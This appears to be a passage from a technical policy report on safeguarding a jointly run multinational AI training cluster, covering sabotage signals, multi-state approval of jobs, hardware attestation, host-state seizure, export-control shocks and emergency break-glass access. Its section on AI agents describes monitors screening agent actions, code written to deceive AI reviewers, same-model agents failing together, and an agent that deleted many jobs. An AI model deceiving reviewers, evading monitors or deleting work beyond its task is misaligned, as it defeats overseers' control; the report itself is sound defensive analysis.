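A sudden rise in restarts may be a sign of sabotage. If failures were independent and averaged 8.6 a day, a run would have more than 20 on only about one day in 4,000. But as *PHOENIX* notes, failures can come in bursts, so real runs will exceed 20 more often. More than 20 restarts in a day should trigger an alert to every state but not block further restarts, because a hard limit would let an attacker halt training by causing 21 faults.

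Restarts often move work to different machines. In the more serious failures that *MoFa* describes, the system has to reassign all the job's hosts, so the manifest cannot list specific hosts, but it can name a pool of approved ones and the software version they must run. Meta's automated maintenance included upgrades to firmware and the operating system kernel, so a job can restart with the same manifest on machines that have since been upgraded.

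On the largest clusters, failures may be too frequent for jobs to rely on ordinary restarts. Jobs commonly save a permanent checkpoint every 100 steps, which is about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds per step. With a failure every 18 minutes on average, and assuming failures are independent, only about one in six of these intervals would pass without one. *PHOENIX* instead proposes keeping a copy of the training state in memory at every step and swapping in a replacement machine. The project would then have to check each replacement as it joins the run. The state the replacement receives from memory would have no entry in the log until the next permanent checkpoint, leaving a gap in the chain of up to about half an hour.

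A valid chain shows the order of the checkpoints, but not whether the computation between them was correct. Faulty chips sometimes produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to them during the Llama 3 period and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. A checkpoint still has a valid hash if it contains wrong numbers, or if someone with root access altered it in memory before the job saved it. To check the computation, the partners could repeat short, randomly chosen stretches of training on another state's machines and compare the results. This works best if the training program produces exactly the same numbers each time, which is difficult to achieve across many accelerators.

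### AI agents that submit jobs

AI agents increasingly do the work that leads to requests to launch training jobs. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic does not say how many of them launch training jobs. If one in ten submitted one job a day, and a person took five minutes to approve each job, reviewers would spend 250 hours a day on approvals.

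Anthropic relies on software for most of its checks. A monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system examines what agents have already done. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the company misses.

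On a joint cluster, agents could submit most jobs within limits that people have signed off on. Any job outside those limits would go to a human co-signer rather than a second agent, even though an agent would answer in seconds at any hour.

A second agent running the same model as the first is a poor substitute for a second person when approving a training job. The two agents have the same weights, so their errors are not independent. A misleading comment in a configuration file that fools one will usually fool the other. Thiergart and colleagues expect attackers to try this kind of deception, and mention code written to deceive AI reviewers. Whoever trained or hosts the model may also have influenced both agents in the same way.

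The SL5 draft addresses a similar weakness in network equipment by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not defeat both. By analogy, two agents built on different models would be better reviewers than two built on the same model. They still would not satisfy the cross-state rule, because an agent has no government of its own and follows whoever controls it. A sensible compromise is to send a request to a person when an agent objects, but never to count an agent's approval as a signature.

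The cross-state rule also requires a requester with a state. When an agent requests a job, the natural choice is the person who gave the agent its task. That person's device could sign a delegation that names the agent, the envelope it may use and an expiry time. Every job request would include this delegation. An agent that starts other agents could pass on only part of its own authority, and their requests would still count as that person's. When one Anthropic employee's agent started other agents and one of them deleted many jobs, this system would also have let Anthropic attach a name to each request.

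The person who assigns the task may not be the only one who controls the agent. If an engineer from state A uses an agent that state B hosts, B's staff could alter the agent's instructions and then approve the job it submits. Let h be the person who gave the task, o the operator of the agent, and c a co-signer. At least one co-signer should satisfy

s(c) ≠ s(h) and s(c) ≠ s(o).

With three partner states, only state C could then approve the request. If each state ran its own agents for its own staff, h and o would belong to the same state, and either of the other two states could approve it.

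## Control that lies beneath the approval system

A quorum restricts only the actions submitted to it. The storage server checks for a foreign signature in software, so someone who can restart the server with different software, read its memory from a lower layer or carry away its disks can bypass that check without filing a request, and the shared log will not record the bypass.

Many of those with such powers are outside the engineering team that the quorum governs. They include the data centre's technicians, the cloud company that owns the machines, and the government whose police can enter the building.

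### The management network

The staff who can replace a server's firmware or operating system through its management controller usually work for the data centre's operator. On a joint cluster, they would therefore probably answer to the host state.

The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a training cluster that has one owner and one tenant. It found that the standards were not designed for AI training, but that many of their controls still apply. It advises operators to treat the management plane as a "Tier-0" network, the class IT departments reserve for systems that control all the others. It recommends isolating this network, hardening the routes to the controllers, monitoring them where possible, vetting firmware suppliers and setting rules for updates. Vetting has limits because so few companies make AI hardware that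 buyers have little leverage over them.

The chip maker NVIDIA already requires some of this. *Security and Identity Management*, part of its requirements for AI clouds, puts management controllers on a restricted network that staff can reach only through one hardened intermediate machine. It also requires more than a password for access to every administrative interface, but it does not require a second person's approval. Audit logs must be kept for at least 30 days, which is shorter than many training runs, so the record of a change made in the first week could be gone before anyone tests the finished model.

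The intermediate machine is a natural place to enforce the quorum. It could be configured to forward a command to a controller only if a foreign co-signer has signed it. Two such machines in series, run by different states, would be better because neither state could let a command through alone. NVIDIA accepts either a physically separate management network or a virtual one. A joint project should insist on the physically separate network, because whoever administers the switches can reconfigure a virtual one.

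### The cloud operator and the identity service

If the partners rent their machines, a hypervisor may run beneath their operating system. A hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and normally has access to the memory of all of them. The cloud operator controls the hypervisor and could use it to copy data from a virtual machine without leaving a trace inside that machine, so root access there would not help the partners notice.

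One safeguard is to rent whole machines without a hypervisor, although the operator may still control the firmware. Another is confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory and keeps the key from the hypervisor. Some cloud companies also build their systems so that their own staff cannot access customers' memory, but customers have to trust the company's claim or rely on an outside audit.

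Administrators of the identity service can bypass the approval system in less noticeable ways. They can enrol a false approver unless the partner states sign the roster of approvers themselves. Administrators can also give people access to files without involving any approver. NVIDIA expects storage systems to look up users' group memberships in a central directory, so adding a colleague to the right group may be enough to let him read a checkpoint. For protected files, the storage servers should use only the signed roster, not the directory.

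### How a machine proves what it is running

Hardware attestation is a way for a machine to prove to a distant party which software it started. It relies on a root of trust, a small protected circuit that holds a private key nobody should be able to read out. NVIDIA requires a root of trust on all platforms in its AI clouds. In general terms, the process works like this:

1. When host 417 is switched on, code that nobody can alter calculates the hash of the firmware before running it. The firmware does the same for the next program, and so on up to the training software. If sᵢ is the i-th program, the circuit updates a running value rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁, H(sᵢ)). The final value, r, is the measurement. Like the head of the shared log, it changes if any item or the order changes.
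2. A verifier, a computer outside the host, sends a fresh random number N.
3. The circuit signs r, N and a new public key p. Only the software it has just measured can use the private half of p.
4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the number is N and looks for r on a list of approved measurements. N stops someone from replaying yesterday's good answer.
5. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts the key to the model's weights with p and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

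Suppose the approved measurement for host 417 begins 64ab, and someone uses the management controller to start a slightly altered operating system whose measurement begins 19d0. The host runs normally, but because its measurement doesn't match, it never receives the key and can't read any checkpoint it opens. Attestation keeps the tampered machine from being used to steal or alter the model, although it doesn't prevent the tampering itself.

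On a joint cluster, each partner state could run its own verifier and hold one share of the key, with two of three shares needed to rebuild it. The host state could then approve an altered machine, but the machine would get only one share. Changes to the list of approved measurements would also need approval from more than one state. A firmware upgrade during a run changes a machine's measurement, so the partners would have to approve the new value first, or the upgraded machine could not get the key.

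Attestation has two weak points that signatures don't fix. The measurement covers only the software the machine started, so it can miss an intruder who takes over that software later. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer to certify that a given key belongs to a genuine chip. A government with power over the manufacturer might order it to certify a fake chip that signs any measurement it is given. The partners could guard against this by jointly recording every chip's public key at delivery and rejecting any other key.

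### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Attesting the host is of limited use if the host's administrator can still read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want each accelerator to be secure even when its host is not. Data would arrive encrypted, the accelerator alone would decrypt it, and it would encrypt the results again before the host could touch them. This requires five features:

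- a root of trust in the accelerator itself, with its own identity, key storage and attestation
- memory that the accelerator can close to the host, whatever software the host runs
- encryption on the links between accelerators, which would also verify one another's identity without relying on the host
- tamper protection for the cores and memory where data has to be unencrypted
- a check that only authorized code runs

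An engineer with two hours of root access to host 417 could then stop the training job but not read the weights, which would remove much of the danger of root access.

The draft finds that current commercial accelerators fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host's main processor, so the accelerator can't enforce them alone. Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, doesn't require users to trust the main processor, but it is not a product.

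This assessment dates from March 2026 and names only one generation of chips. The partners would have to repeat it for whatever they buy, asking in particular about physical attack. They would also have to ask early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers cannot influence a vendor's plans after the fact.

### People who can touch the machines

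Technicians, guards, cleaners and repair contractors can all get close to the hardware. Anyone with time alone at a rack could remove a drive, attach a device or swap a component, and the software running on the cluster might record only a brief fault. Encryption protects the data on a removed drive. NVIDIA requires encrypted drives, and requires operators to wipe memory and reset firmware settings when they replace hardware.

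The SL5 draft relies on the building's physical security to protect against the other two. It adapts American rules for rooms that hold classified information. The protected rooms have no wireless devices, no windows unless safety codes require them, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Shielding stops equipment from leaking readable radio signals. The Foundation for American Innovation says ordinary data-centre standards rarely address this risk. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on whether the protected material is locked away.

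Those guards will normally come from the host state, and both of the people the draft requires in the room may too. A joint project could apply the cross-state rule to room entry, so that one of the two always comes from another state. The escort time needed depends on the size of the cluster. Meta's Llama 3 run had about six hardware faults a day. If each took a technician an hour, a single foreign escort could cover them. A cluster with 80 failures a day, with the same share from hardware as in Meta's run, would need about 62 escort hours a day, or eight full shifts.

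### Executives and the dispute over ASL-3

A laboratory's two-person rule binds its own staff but not the managers of the company that owns the data centre, who can send technicians to a rack, change the entry rules or tell a supervisor to ignore a violation. The laboratory's own executives are in a similar position if they can decide who approves what.

Critics and defenders of Anthropic have argued in public about whether its ASL-3 commitments cover people at cloud companies who can get to the machines. The commitments exclude "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines by their access to systems that process model weights. One critic argued that data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft meet this definition because they have physical access to the machines. The commitments would then exclude people at rival companies with a motive to steal the weights. Otherwise, Anthropic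 has promised to stop them, which the critic doubted it could do.

An Anthropic employee replied that the exclusion concerns people with authorized access to the weights. The threat model therefore includes partner companies' staff who can reach the machines but are not authorized to access the weights, and the employee believed Anthropic was highly protected against them. The employee said they did not know why the definition was worded this way, or every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

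Another defender pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however privileged, could access customers' data. An outside security firm had examined the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that attackers with physical access have a long record of defeating such designs, and estimated that a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack could read the weights unencrypted.

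The two sides were partly talking about different attacks. The absence of operator accounts is good evidence that a curious administrator can't get in, but much weaker evidence that someone who opens the machine can't. The critic offered an estimate and no demonstration, but vendors exclude physical attack from their threat models, which supports the worry. The critic's reading of the definition fits the published wording better, while the employee's fits the stated intention. To avoid that kind of argument, the partner states' agreement should list the operator's technicians, managers and executives by role, and treat them like any other contractors who depend on the host.

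### The host state

The host state controls the building, the power supply and the law that applies there. Its police can seize the machines. Its courts or ministries can order the operator to hand over access and might forbid the operator to tell the other partners. Approval rules can't prevent any of this, because the people carrying it out don't submit requests to the cluster.

Encryption can still limit what the host gains. If the stored weights are encrypted and the key is split among three states, the host can't read the data it seizes from machines that are switched off. Cutting the power to running machines also leaves the host with unreadable data, because ordinary memory soon loses its contents and a restart needs another state's share of the key. A raid on running machines is more dangerous because the weights are unencrypted inside the accelerators, where only tamper protection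 keeps the host from reading them. With good hardware, the partners can ensure that an attempted theft only stops the cluster, but they can't prevent the host from stopping it.

They could make it less damaging by keeping an encrypted copy of recent checkpoints in another state and continuing the run there. The SL5 draft already requires encrypted physical media for large transfers out of its protected enclaves. But sending a model abroad is an export, which the host state can restrict by law.

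### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the US government used export law to cut off foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity.

Accounts of what happened next differ. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed administration official said that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

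On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever located. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes this main order from a copy of the letter. The order included "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners already inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to the Reuters report, his stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

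The letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and expressly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night, though it objected that the bypass it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's foreign staff lost access too, and says the company shut out everyone else because it could not screen users by nationality.

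The staff regained access in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted US organizations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic's foreign employees therefore needed a licence for Mythos 5 for 14 days and for Fable 5 for 18 days.

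The order may have been unlawful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. None of this helped during the 18 days, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and the department withdrew the order before any reported ruling.

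The wording quoted from the letter made no exception for allies, including the UK AI Security Institute, which had spent the weeks before the release testing Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, mocked the idea of banning Britain from the best American models.

### When every foreign co-signer is gone

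The letter concerned access to models, and no public account describes its effect on Anthropic's two-party approvals. On a joint cluster, however, a co-signer may have to inspect checkpoints, code and test results, and a host government could treat each of these as controlled technology. The government could then use a similar letter to remove every foreign co-signer in an evening, even if the letter did not mention the quorum.

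Export law is only one of the available tools. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic warned investors it might face "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff because of its positions on AI policy. The warning describes a risk, not something that has happened. Homeland Security Newswire, citing The Information, reports that even before the letter, US officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, until the industry objected.

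Co-signers who work from their own countries don't need visas, but an order like Lutnick's would apply to them too, since it covered every destination, so the operator would have to stop sending them requests. Homeland Security Newswire recommends a published, risk-based system for vetting foreign staff instead of excluding them. That would make a sudden ban less likely, but if the host does the vetting, it also chooses its partners' co-signers.

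The partners could ask the host for a permanent exemption before they install any machines. The letter of 26 June shows that a government can write one for named organizations and their foreign staff. It could also cancel the exemption by another letter, so the agreement must specify what the cluster does if the foreign co-signers disappear. There are three basic choices:

| Default when no foreign co-signer can act | What the host state gains | Main cost to the others |
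|---|---|---|
| The quorum shrinks to those who remain | Full control | The guarantee is gone when they need it |
| The approved run continues, with no new privileged actions | Perhaps a finished model on its own territory | They pay for a model they may not be able to reach |
| The run saves an encrypted checkpoint and stops | The power to halt the project | Lost time and idle machines |

The first choice rewards the host for removing its partners. The second may not be a neutral freeze, because an approved run could continue through much or all of a ban like the one on Fable 5. The Llama 3 run, for example, needed significant help from staff only about once every 18 days.

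The third choice is the safest against theft and alteration, but the host should not carry it out. The partners could make the accelerators' keys expire every few days unless two states renew them. If the host excluded one partner, it could still renew the keys with the other, but if it excluded both, the keys would expire and training would stop. Some repairs might remain possible under the emergency rules. Expiry works only if the host cannot turn back the accelerators' clocks or read the keys from their memory, which again depends on how well the chips resist physical tampering.

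## How companies run emergency access

If a cluster requires valid signatures for every privileged action, a fault in its signature check can block its own repair. Suppose a faulty update damages the roster of approvers on the storage servers, so that every server rejects every signature. The engineers know they need to reinstall yesterday's roster, but the servers treat that as a privileged action and reject the signatures on the request too. The cluster stays locked even if every approver in every partner state is available and willing to sign.

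Barrett and colleagues justify break-glass access because an authorization system can refuse legitimate requests on a large scale, and somebody then has to bypass it to repair it.

Safeguards have delayed emergency repairs. During an API outage, Google's security checks rejected an attempt to undo a change because the configuration system was so complex (Google, 2013). Engineers undid it at 7:15 p.m., and all traffic was flowing again by 7:58. To help the recovery, they switched off some monitoring systems that were triggering the bug. This was reasonable, but an insider might do the same to avoid being seen. Emergency work therefore needs a record that the people doing the repair cannot switch off.

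### Overrides that depend on what broke

An emergency route is useless if it depends on the system that has failed. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google discovered this on 27 September 2012. Google employees used an internal password manager to share passwords for outside services, including the wireless network on the company's commuter buses. When the transport team emailed thousands of employees that the bus password had changed, so many looked it up that the password manager stopped responding. Traffic moved to a backup copy, which failed in the same way. The engineer on call had never dealt with a failure of this service, which had run for five years without an outage.

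Restarting the service required one of the smart cards that Google kept in safes at several offices. An engineer in Australia could not open the safe there because its combination was stored in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorized the combination of another safe, but the card from that safe produced an error. The Australian team then spent an hour drilling its safe open, but its cards produced the same error. After another hour, the engineers realized they had been inserting the cards the wrong way round.

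Keeping cards in several offices protected Google against losing a card or a building, but not against losing the service that held a safe's combination. For hours, staff could not use even the cards they could reach, because nobody had practised with them. The drill also shows that a safe only delays people who have time alone with it, so a safe is poor protection for emergency keys stored on the host state's territory.

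Facebook had a larger failure of this kind on 4 October 2021. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*, staff doing planned maintenance issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres, and the command cut every connection in it. An auditing tool should have stopped the command, but a bug let it through. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

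The failure also cut off Facebook's DNS servers, which were still working. These servers turn names such as facebook.com into network addresses. Facebook (2021) reports that its engineers could not access the data centres by the normal route because the networks were down, and that the loss of DNS broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate connection for use when the main network fails, was down too. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

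Accounts differ on how much physical security hindered recovery from Facebook's October 2021 outage. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees were locked out of their offices because their digital badges stopped working. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not get into the data centres, whereas Facebook describes only a delay. Measurements in ThousandEyes' *facebook outage analysis* support Facebook's claim that the backbone failed before DNS, but outside measurements of a network cannot show how much trouble staff had entering the buildings.

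Facebook eventually regained access by sending people to the machines. The partners in a joint cluster can also do this, but the people nearest to the machines will usually work for the host state. If all remote access fails at once, the host may be the only partner that can still act.

Shared dependencies therefore matter more than the number of routes. If normal access fails on one day in 1,000 and the emergency route independently fails on one day in 100, both will be down on one day in 100,000. But if half the failures of normal access come from a component the emergency route also needs, such as the identity service, both will be down on about one day in 2,000, or 50 times as often. Before relying on an override, the partners should list everything it needs, including door locks, telephones and the written copy of the combination. They can then compare this list with the failures the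 override is supposed to repair.

### Credentials that outlast the outage

Google applies the same reasoning to login credentials in its advice on recovery. It says emergency credentials should not come from the single sign-on system, which gives staff one login for many services, unless the company can replace that system with a simple version that depends on few other systems.

Deciding how long emergency credentials should last is harder. Just-in-time access relies on credentials that expire quickly, but Google warns that these become a "time bomb" if an outage outlasts them. Emergency credentials therefore have to stay valid for longer than any outage the company expects, despite the added security risk.

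An outage may also begin just before staff are due to renew their credentials. If credentials last L days and staff renew them every P days, only L − P days may remain when the outage starts. To cover an outage of D days, L must be at least D + P. With weekly renewal, credentials must last ten days to cover a three-day outage. During that time the holder has a standing privilege, and anyone who steals the credentials may be able to use them without waiting for an emergency.

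People also need a way to talk when the company's chat service is down or an attacker is reading it. Google recommends choosing a tool with as few dependencies as possible. Conference calls are an old alternative, but they increasingly run over the internet. On a joint cluster, the choice of tool also affects security, because a co-signer who receives an urgent request over an unfamiliar channel has to be sure who is asking.

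Google also prepares for outages in which its staff cannot coordinate worldwide. It places self-contained critical services on racks in many regions, so that some responders can still reach each rack. They repair what they can reach first, then work outward. Google accepts that responders may not know where they are most needed and that regions may end up in different states of repair. On a joint cluster, the same arrangement would let one state bypass joint authorization, because a broken cable would entitle its engineers to act alone.

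### Google's four guidelines

Barrett and colleagues recommend four limits on break-glass access:

- Very few people should be able to use it. In general, these are the site reliability engineers, who are responsible for keeping services running.
- When it bypasses the checks on network access, it should work only from specific rooms with extra physical security, which Google calls panic rooms.
- The company should closely monitor every use.
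- The teams that run the services should test it regularly.

The panic rooms reverse one of Google's normal security principles. Usually, being inside a Google building gives an employee no special access, because the network checks the user's and the device's credentials. In an emergency those checks may have failed, so the company trusts the location and guards it more heavily. The guards and engineers at a single company have the same employer, but on a joint cluster the state that guards the room decides who gets in.

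Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter on past incidents, describes engineers using panic rooms, which had backup access to the live systems. In one incident, engineers changed the settings of a system that protects Google's services from abuse. The change made almost all of Google's externally facing systems crash repeatedly, and many internal tools also failed. Some of the on-call engineers thought the corporate network had failed and moved to the panic rooms.

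The engineer who had made the change happened to be watching live communication channels, which the chapter describes as luck. The engineer noticed complaints there and reversed the change within five minutes, although some services took up to an hour to recover. Google reports that its backup tools and access methods worked well, but that engineers needed to know them better and test them more often. The incident is good evidence that staff could get backup access, but weaker evidence that they could have used it to repair a longer outage.

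Testing has its own risks. In another incident from the same chapter, Google blocked access to one database out of a hundred to see what depended on it. Many services failed within minutes. Engineers stopped the test and tried to restore the old permissions, but the rollback failed because they had never tested it. They restored access within an hour using another method, which they had tested before. Google now requires thorough testing of rollback procedures before any test on this scale.

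Google suggests making regular practice mandatory by setting a maximum time between exercises and having team leads remind people when one is due. A lead can excuse someone who regularly does equivalent work. The engineers with the upside-down smart cards were unfamiliar with their emergency tools. Google also keeps such tools similar to the everyday ones, so that staff have less to learn under stress. For example, it added an emergency mode to extensions for its Chrome browser, which staff already used for remote access.

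### Emergencies that still allow a second signature

Engineers can handle some emergencies while still getting a second person's approval. Barrett and colleagues count broad multi-party approval as a useful form of break-glass access. A colleague approves the engineer's access rather than a single command, which removes the normal limits on what the engineer can do.

It doesn't help when the approval system is down, so a company needs different overrides for different failures. The table combines Google's practices in a way that Google does not.

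| What is missing in the emergency | Override | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for this particular repair | Broad approval of a powerful role | A second person agrees beforehand |
| Time to review the code | Emergency deployment flag | A record, two notices and a later check |
| A working approval system | Direct access from a panic room | A guarded room, a small group of users and monitoring |

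Protection weakens from the first row to the last. A joint project should therefore make engineers start with the first row and explain why it was not enough before they go further. Otherwise someone who expects a foreign co-signer to refuse could declare a more serious emergency.

### One emergency deployment at Google

The override in Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), Google's check that only reviewed software runs under a service's identity, shows what remains when a company skips prior approval. Suppose the program that makes photo previews starts crashing at three in the morning, and the engineer on call has a one-line fix. Code review and a normal build would take too long. According to Google's description, the emergency procedure works as follows:

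1. She submits the job with an emergency response flag and a written justification.
2. The job starts even if nobody has reviewed the code and the trusted build system has not built it.
3. BAB logs the details of the job, her justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code.
4. BAB notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service's identity.
5. BAB's regular check of running jobs later flags the violation, and the owners can replace the job with a reviewed version.

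Because of the snapshot, she can't simply delete the evidence afterwards. Her colleagues can also compare the emergency version with the reviewed fix and, if it contains three extra lines, ask what they were for. But the snapshot doesn't show what the program did while it was running. The emergency version presumably ran with the service's usual credentials, so it could have read any photos the normal program can read.

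Notifying both the service's owners and the central team is better than notifying only one of them. The owners know whether the fix makes sense, and the central team does not have to rely on them to report a colleague. But both notices may be overlooked during an outage. In the Friday incident, repeated alerts overwhelmed the engineers on call and flooded both the regular and the emergency communication channels. An attacker could even cause an outage so that notices of break-glass use are missed. These notices should therefore go to someone who is not working on the repair.

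Google also uses the override when BAB has failed and would block a deployment. Google's description does not explain how the log entry and notices, which normally come from BAB, are created in that case. A joint cluster would need a separate system to create them, so that overrides are still properly recorded when the authorization system fails.

Google's description mentions no second approver before the job starts. The procedure detects misuse instead of preventing it, which makes sense when the main danger is a longer outage and the company can undo most mistakes. It is much less suitable for a program that can read a model's weights, because the company cannot recover a copy that has left its systems by the time someone reads the notice.

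### The override that Google offers its customers

Google built a version of Binary Authorization for customers of Google Kubernetes Engine, its service for running containers with the Kubernetes cluster manager. *Deploy only what you trust* (Guo) introduced the beta version, which lets customers require signatures on software before it starts. In an emergency, an engineer can add a break-glass annotation, a short label in the job's configuration, and the software starts even if it violates the policy. The audit log records the annotation so the customer's incident team can review the deployment later.

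| | Google's internal BAB | Kubernetes Engine beta, as Guo describes it |
|---|---|---|
| How the engineer invokes it | Emergency response flag | Annotation in the deployment |
| Written justification | Required | Not mentioned |
| Evidence | Job details and a snapshot of the code | Audit log entry with the annotation |
| Automatic notice | Central security team and service owners | Not mentioned |
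| Later check of running jobs | At least daily | Not mentioned |

Google may have added to the product since the beta, and customers can build some of the missing parts themselves, for example by setting an alert on the log entry. But a log that someone has to search is a weaker safeguard than an automatic alert. If partner states adopted the beta version unchanged, anyone allowed to deploy software might be able to bypass the signature check by adding one label. The scheduler should reject the label unless it comes with the approval the partners require for emergencies.

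### Reviewing each use afterwards

Google normally leaves the review of break-glass use to the team concerned. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a team that reviews the previous week's on-call events at its weekly meeting. Teammates know the work, so they can spot even a well-disguised action, such as a colleague repeatedly using emergency access to open an unusual resource he probably doesn't need. Having to explain each use to colleagues also encourages engineers to use the normal tools and improve them.

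A second kind of review checks for security breaches, and Google tends to centralize it. Suppose an intruder takes over accounts in four teams and uses emergency access once in each. Each team sees only one odd event, with a plausible reason. A central team can see that all four happened within two days and came from the same workstation. Barrett and colleagues make this argument mainly about outside attackers who move from one team to another, but a coordinated group of insiders would leave a similar pattern.

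Frequent break-glass use usually means a normal tool is missing. For example, 28 of a cluster's 40 break-glass uses in three months might be to restart a storage server that has stopped responding. If engineers had a separate operation that could only restart that server, reviewers would have 12 break-glass uses left to examine, or about one a week. An insider could also no longer pass off a malicious use as another storage restart.

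Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that values careful auditing, reviews can become rubber stamps and break-glass use can become routine. The number of uses is therefore worth reporting to every partner state. A number near zero can also be a bad sign, because staff may have found an unofficial way around the controls or nobody may have tested the override lately.

### What after-the-fact review assumes

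These procedures depend on a single employer. Google can discipline an engineer who misuses the override, and its central security team works for the company that the misuse would harm. Barrett and colleagues also advise auditors to work with departments such as legal and human resources. On a joint cluster, those departments would belong to several governments with different laws.

In a simple model, review deters a person from misusing emergency access only if pL is greater than G, where p is the chance that a reviewer catches the misuse, L is what the person then loses, and G is what the person gains from it. A company can raise p with better logs and more careful reviewers, but that deters little when an official acts on orders and L is close to zero. The official's government may still lose something, such as its partners' trust or its own access to the model, but only if the other states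 can prove what happened and are willing to respond.

The emergency notices and BAB's daily alerts would both have to go to every partner state, because the central security team and the service's owners might answer to the same government as the engineer. Each state would also need some power to stop an emergency deployment once it learns of one.

Weekly review is also too slow for some harms. An engineer can cancel a job on Monday and explain it on Friday with little lasting damage. But a checkpoint altered on Monday could affect four days of training by Friday, and the project might have to discard that work.

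### When the customer has to approve

Some cloud services require approval from someone outside the provider's operations team, which is closer to what partner states need. Barrett and colleagues mention customer approval as one possible condition for letting support staff see a customer's records. Google Cloud's Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox both provide this control. When a member of the provider's staff needs to see the customer's data, often to solve a support case, they file a request that the customer accepts or rejects. The customer has its own reasons to refuse, which makes it more like a foreign co-signer than a colleague would be.

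Customer Lockbox has three exceptions, however. Microsoft does not have to ask for the customer's approval when it must act urgently outside its standard procedures, for example in a major outage or a security incident. It also does not have to ask when it receives an external legal demand for data, or when its engineers come across customer data by accident while troubleshooting the underlying platform. All three situations have close equivalents on a joint cluster.

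| Exception | Provider's reason for it | Equivalent on a joint cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Waiting for the customer could prolong an outage or lose data | The host declares an emergency and acts alone |
| Legal demand | The provider has to obey the law | A court or ministry orders the operator to hand over access |
| Accidental exposure | Engineers have to repair the layers beneath the customer's systems | A technician working on a host can read its memory |

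Google also recognizes production alerts and legal requests as reasons for its staff to access customer data. With a legal request, the law may forbid Google from telling the customer. Terms differ between services and change over time, so the partners would have to check the current contract of any provider they used.

These exceptions are the nearest existing example of a single-state bypass. In an emergency, the provider decides whether the exception applies, even though the approval rule is meant to restrain the provider. Most customers can accept this because a provider that abused its exceptions would risk losing business. But a host state might value one copy of a powerful model far more than its reputation as a host.

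In June 2025, Microsoft announced Data Guardian, a related arrangement for European customers. Microsoft staff who live in Europe approve and monitor remote access by the company's engineers, and a tamper-evident log records that access. Unlike ordinary two-person approval, this arrangement specifies where the approver must live. It is also a useful precedent for supervising sessions in progress.

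But the European approvers still work for Microsoft, and the cross-state rule depends on whom approvers answer to, not where they live. If the American parent company received a lawful order from its government, it could pressure its European staff or try to replace them. They might refuse, and European law might support them, so the arrangement has some value. On a joint cluster, an approver employed by another partner state would be in a much stronger position to refuse.

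A contract can narrow the exception for emergencies, for example by defining what counts as an outage, but it cannot remove the exception for court orders, which a provider must obey whatever the contract says. Customers can make a court order less useful by holding the encryption keys for their stored data themselves, though this does little to protect weights in use during training.

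## Emergency access that no single state can use alone

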